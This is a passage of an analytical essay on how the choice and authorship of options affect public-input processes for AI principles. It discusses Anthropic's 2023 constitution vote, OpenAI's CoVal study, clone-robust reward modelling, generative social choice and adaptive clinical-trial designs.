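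Researchers wrote 21 starter statements for the 2023 public vote, and participants wrote the rest. Seven of the 21 came from principles in Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without starter statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

Huang and colleagues think their choice of starters probably made no material difference. Moderation had cut the 1,127 submissions to 275 statements, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the starters. If the website had picked 30 of the 275 statements at random for a late participant, only two or three would have been starters, which supports their view.

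The final list also gives them some support. Based on a comparison of wording, 9 of the 21 starters got into the public constitution, either alone or merged with a participant's statement. That rate, 43 percent, is about the same as for statements in general. But 5 of the 7 starters based on Anthropic's constitution got in, compared with 4 of the other 14. Much of that gap comes from eight starters that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial, such as one about prioritizing marginalized communities. None of the eight got in, and six were among the other 14.

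The researchers wrote all or part of 9 of the public's 75 principles, and 5 of those 9 came from Anthropic. This slightly inflates the overlap between the two constitutions.

This count leaves out indirect influence. The starters were meant to show people what to write, and the pilots suggest that they did. The first participant had only the starters to vote on before adding a statement. The next few saw the starters along with statements by people who had just read them. A starter could have shaped dozens of later statements this way, even if most of their authors never saw it.

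Anyone can test the direct effect by deleting the 21 starters from the published votes and rerunning the selection. To test the indirect effect, researchers would have to give separate groups of participants different starters.

An earlier survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 vote, suggests that authorship can matter a lot. In June 2023 it asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". Participants compared answers two at a time and could add their own. According to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organizers wrote 92 of the 136 answers and participants wrote 44, but participants wrote all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, participants would write all of the top five in about one of every 330 such surveys.

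The organizers had written their statements to find out which risks AI companies should test for. The two statements participants liked most were about understanding and regulating the technology, and the other three in the top five were about preventing its misuse. If the survey had included only the organizers' statements, its top five would have been entirely different.

Some of this may be luck. Participants' statements arrived later and so probably went through fewer comparisons, which makes extreme scores more likely in both directions. The lowest-ranked statement, in favor of letting AI "run wild", also reads as if a participant wrote it.

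The organizers also removed some statements. They cut one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" because nobody could act on it. The removal made sense in a survey about which tests to build, but it left people who held that view with nothing to vote for, and readers of the final ranking can't tell how many there were.

### Who wrote the responses at OpenAI

In OpenAI's 2025 study, language models wrote all the responses that participants ranked. OpenAI has described this step in two slightly different ways. In August 2025, it said it had generated three responses to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues say that a model listed different views of the ideal answer, a model wrote responses to match them, and the researchers picked four at random. Random selection could, by chance, have produced four responses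 from similar viewpoints.

On either account, participants could not add a response. Someone who disliked all four still had to put one of them first.

Participants could add their own criteria for a good answer. The prompts in CoVal-full average about 15 criteria each, six of them ready-made, so participants must have written about nine per prompt. But about 17 people rated each ready-made criterion, so under the fourth-root rule it gets about twice the weight of a criterion that only its author rated. If all the average ratings were equal, the six ready-made criteria would together outweigh the nine that participants wrote.

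In practice the average ratings are probably not equal. People who bother to write a criterion are likely to rate it highly, whereas high and low ratings from 17 people partly cancel out. The participants' criteria may therefore have had more influence than their weights suggest. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers or missed things they cared about.

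### How an extra option can change the winner

Suppose five people rank two responses, A and B. Three prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins. Then somebody adds a third response, C:

| Voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A | B, C, A |

One common way to combine rankings is to average each option's position. This gives the same order as awarding 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. A gets 2 points from each of three voters, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of those three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C came last with 2 points.

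The result changed because two voters can now put A two places below B, while the other three can put B only one place below A.

Hitzig and colleagues averaged positions in this way to get the crowd's ranking in CoVal. They report that their scores matched this ranking about 75 percent of the time, but part of the ranking may depend on which other responses were shown. They could check this by deleting each response in turn and counting how often the remaining ones change places, much like the vote-removal tests on Chatbot Arena.

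The 2023 vote was less exposed to this problem because people judged each statement separately, so adding a statement does not change how many people agree with the others. But it can push another statement off a list limited to 95 ideas, and it can change the opinion groups, because the algorithm computes them from all the votes. If participants had added 20 statements about free speech, the groups might have split mainly over free speech.

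Average-rank scoring lacks a property that voting theorists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives". A method has this property if the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any method that has this property, respects unanimous preferences and always produces a consistent group ranking must copy one voter's ranking.

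There is also a case for letting C count. The two voters who ranked C between B and A may dislike A more strongly than the other three dislike B, and average-rank scoring captures some of that. But they can express it only if there is a response they would rank between B and A, and at OpenAI, whether one was written depended on a language model.

### Near-duplicates

A weaker requirement is that adding copies of an option should not change the result. Tideman introduced this idea in 1987 as "independence of clones". In voting theory, options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In the example, C is a clone of B because all five voters rank it immediately below B. C could be a slightly clumsier rewrite of B, so anyone who wanted B to win could have made that happen by adding a worse copy.

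Language models make such copies very easy to produce. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that people can copy a model's response, or even a whole model, and change it slightly.

The same weakness affects a standard way of training chatbots. Developers ask people to choose between two responses, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model assumes the Bradley-Terry formula used in the Chatbot Arena rankings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method is not robust to near-duplicates, because it ranks responses by their average win rates, which depend on which other responses are in the data.

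The score that determines the order of the responses is

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\, P(x \text{ beats } y)$$

where the sum runs over all the responses $y$ in the data, $w(y)$ is the weight of each, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself. The standard method gives every response the same weight. Suppose that a chatbot can describe Paris in terms of its art, its romance or its food, and that people choose between the descriptions as follows:

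| | Against art | Against romance | Against food | Score with one food description | Score with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 60% | | 70% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Art | | 40% | 85% | 58.3% | 65.0% |

Romance beats art head to head and leads when there is one description of each kind. If someone adds a second, nearly identical description of the food, art takes the lead because it does especially well against food. A chatbot trained on these scores would then talk about museums instead of candlelit dinners.

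Procaccia and colleagues found a change like this when they used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of raters with different tastes. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

To fix this, they give similar responses less weight. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible meanings. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, so a near-copy takes most of its weight from the original. In the example, the two food descriptions would share the weight of one, and romance would stay ahead at 60 to 58.3. In their experiment, the weighted method gave almost the same rewards with and without the duplicates.

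The researchers acknowledge that one artificial experiment can't show how often duplicates cause trouble in real training data. Their proof also assumes that people find near-copies almost equally good. In the example with A, B and C, everybody prefers B to C, and B still beats A, 0.575 to 0.55, even if A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each. To calculate the weights, someone also has to define the space of everything a chatbot could have said. Procaccia and colleagues used a simple high-dimensional cube, and other choices gave similar results.

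Another approach is to look for a response that no other response beats in a majority vote. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins with or without C. When the majorities run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a method called maximal lotteries gives several responses a probability of being chosen. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that exact duplicates do not affect this method, and that a training technique called Nash learning from human feedback uses the same idea.

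A better scoring method can deal with much of the trouble that extra options and copies cause, but no scoring method can make up for an option that nobody wrote.

### Why a sensitivity analysis misses this

A sensitivity analysis reuses votes that people have already cast. The statistician can delete a statement from the data but can't add a new one, because nobody has voted on it.

Missing votes are easier to deal with because, unlike missing statements, the statistician can list them, and each could only have been "agree", "disagree" or "pass". There is also no scale for how far a set of statements is from the original, so it is hard to say what a tipping point would be.

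Drug trials avoid the problem by drawing narrower conclusions. A trial that compares two drugs can show which works better, and nobody concludes that the winner is the best drug anyone could make. A company could likewise say that, of these 275 statements, the public most supported the ones on the list. That would be easy and accurate, but people who hear that the public chose a chatbot's principles will probably assume that the public could have chosen anything.

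### Writing the options again

If a model wrote the options, the company can have the same model or a different one write new options and check whether the conclusion holds. OpenAI could produce 20 new sets of responses to the same prompts and ask people to rank them.

OpenAI would first have to state its conclusion in a form that makes sense for new responses, such as "people preferred a balanced answer to one that took a side" rather than "the third response won." If that conclusion held in all 20 sets, OpenAI could be 95 percent confident that the conclusion would fail in fewer than about 14 percent of sets written in the same way.

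The phrase "in the same way" is an important limit, because the instructions to the model affect what it writes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tried four methods, in which the model wrote statements from the topic alone, in the role of a particular kind of person, after reading 100 earlier statements, or with both a role and the earlier statements. The researchers preferred roles without the earlier statements, partly because these gave "a more interesting distribution of alternatives". That is a fair reason when testing an algorithm, but it also shows that the method changes the options, so a company should vary the instructions as well as the model.

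*Habermolt* (2026) includes a comparison designed to test whether biases in the writing step still matter after AI agents rank the statements on people's behalf. In one version, the model writes 15 statements that each take a different approach. In the other, it repeatedly tries to write the strongest position.

When a model drafts statements from people's opinions, researchers can check whether the order of the opinions affects the drafts. This takes computer time but no new participants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from a British experiment in which small groups wrote opinions on subjects such as the minimum wage and a model drafted statements for them. The original experimenters had put the opinions into about 20 random orders for each prompt, which turned 301 prompts into 6,020. If a draft changes substantially when the same opinions arrive in a different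 order, the option depends on something no participant would think relevant.

Regenerating the options won't reveal a point of view that every set leaves out. Language models learn from much of the same text, so even 20 sets of responses could have the same gap. If people in rural Senegal would answer the question about polygyny in a way that no model generates, the result will still look stable. Asking a few people from the relevant public to write a response to each prompt would help, and it would cost little compared with the rankings.

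### Splitting participants among option sets

When participants write the options, the company can run several processes side by side, since it can't simply run the writing step again. Suppose it randomly divides 1,000 people into four groups of 250. Two groups begin with one set of starter statements and two with another, and nobody sees statements from outside their own group. The company then compares the four lists of principles.

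The comparison needs two groups for each set of starters because any two groups will write different lists, even from the same starters. If groups with the same starters share 60 percent of their principles and groups with different starters share 58 percent, the starters probably made little difference. If groups with different starters share only 30 percent, the starters made a large difference. With only four groups, a small gap would not mean much. Eight groups of 125 would better show how much lists differ by chance.

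Splitting people into groups doesn't have to reduce the number of votes on each statement. A quarter of the people will write roughly a quarter of the statements, so each statement gets about as many votes as before. But each group has fewer ideas to choose from. The company can make up for this by pooling the statements at the end and asking a new sample to vote on them. This produces a single list and shows whether one group's favorites appeal to people who never saw that group's starters.

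The equivalent for OpenAI's study would be to show half the participants one model's responses and the other half responses to the same prompts from another company's model. If both groups pointed to the same changes in the Model Spec, the choice of model would matter much less.

I think this is the most useful of the tests for a company with an ordinary budget, because it covers what participants write as well as what the organizers write.

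### Guarantees that cover unwritten statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious procedure, with a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible statement on a topic, including those nobody has written. OpenAI paid for part of the work through its grant program on democratic inputs.

The aim is a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure relies on a language model for two tasks: predicting how highly a given person would rate any statement, and writing the best possible statement for a group. It works like this:

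1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is as high as possible.
2. The 20 people who like that statement most count as represented and drop out.
3. The model does the same for the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on until there are five statements.

The guarantee is that no group of 20 or more has been ignored, meaning that there is no statement all its members would rate at, say, 5 or above while all of them rate the statement that represents them below 5.

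The proof starts with any 20 people who would all rate some statement at least 5, and looks at the first round in which one of them dropped out. All 20 were still there at the start of that round, so the model could have written their statement. It chose one whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, so everyone who dropped out in that round rated the chosen statement 5 or more. At least one of the 20 therefore has a statement they rate 5 or more.

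All of this assumes the model performs both tasks perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, on 100 Americans' views about abortion. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the predicted order was correct 87 percent of the time.

The writing is harder to check because nobody knows what the best possible statement is. The researchers compared the model's statements with those of participants, in random groups of four. The best of the model's four attempts beat all four people's statements 79 percent of the time, judged by the lowest rating in the group. But the model predicted these ratings, rather than people giving them.

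The model also has to be able to consider enough people's opinions at once. In the example with 100 people, no procedure can give the guarantee if the model can consider only 16 people at a time, however many times it is asked. The proof relies on rather artificial opinions, in which many small groups each have a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure than that, as they surely do, a random sample is enough, and the sample size needed does not depend on how many people take part.

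In August 2024 the researchers produced five statements about abortion from the first 100 people's answers and showed them to 100 others. They then matched each person to a statement, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is impressive, but the matching used people's own ratings to make the fit as good as possible. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for five representative statements without using the procedure, the figure was 78. Most of the success seems to come from the model's ability to write statements people like, and only a little from the procedure that carries the guarantee.

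*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, addresses the fact that the original guarantee breaks down when the model makes mistakes. It proves a new guarantee that weakens gradually as the mistakes get larger. For example, the new guarantee might rule out only an ignored group of 30 instead of 20, or only a group that would gain at least two rating points. A company can run the new procedure without knowing how large the model's errors are, but it has to measure them to know how strong the guarantee is.

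Fish and colleagues also propose a safeguard they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the model's list alongside statements other participants wrote, and the organizers adopt the list only if none of those statements reveals an ignored group. Real votes then replace the model's predictions, but only for statements that somebody has written.

The method doesn't quite fit a constitution. The 2023 researchers wanted principles that every opinion group could accept, but this method produces a list of viewpoints that may contradict each other. A chatbot could not follow all five statements at once when three support legal abortion and one opposes it. The method would suit a company that wanted to offer users a choice of several default behaviors, or find out which views its own options had left out. Somebody would still have to decide which statements are on-topic. And if people form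 their opinions in response to the question, as Converse's work suggests many do, the model may be predicting opinions that do not exist yet.

### Trials that add treatments

Some drug trials change which treatments they test while they are running. In a platform trial, investigators test several treatments at once under a single protocol, drop those that aren't working and add new ones as they become available. The protocol sets out in advance how they will do this.

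STAMPEDE, a British-led trial in prostate cancer, began in 2005 by comparing standard care with five other combinations of treatments. In 2011 the investigators added abiraterone, a drug that blocks the production of male hormones. As a comparison group, they used only patients randomly assigned to standard care over the same period, because any general improvement in cancer care since 2005 would otherwise have made abiraterone look better than it was. In 2017 they reported that the drug had reduced the risk of death by about 37 percent.

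ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, is a draft guideline for confirmatory trials in which the sponsor plans beforehand how the design may change after an interim look at the data. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on June 25, 2025. Comments in the European Union were due by November 30, 2025, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*. In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still presented the text as a consultation on its page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* includes a request that the guideline explicitly recognize platform trials.

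A public vote could compare late statements with the starter statements over the same period, as a trial compares a new treatment with standard care. If late voters agree with the starter statements less often than early voters do, the analysts have a reason to adjust the scores of late statements upwards.

Closing submissions before the deciding vote would be simpler still. One sample of the public would write statements, the researchers would moderate and merge them, and a second sample would then vote on a random selection of the resulting statements. The options would be as fixed as the treatments in an ordinary trial, so the researchers would not need to adjust for statements added late.

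Rules like these, written before anyone takes part, would settle when a statement can enter and how to compare it fairly with the others, but they would not help with statements that nobody thought of. The STAMPEDE investigators did not have this problem, because their result for abiraterone holds even if a better drug is still in development. A company that presents a list as the public's principles is also making a claim about the statements missing from it, and it can only support that claim by trying other sets of options.
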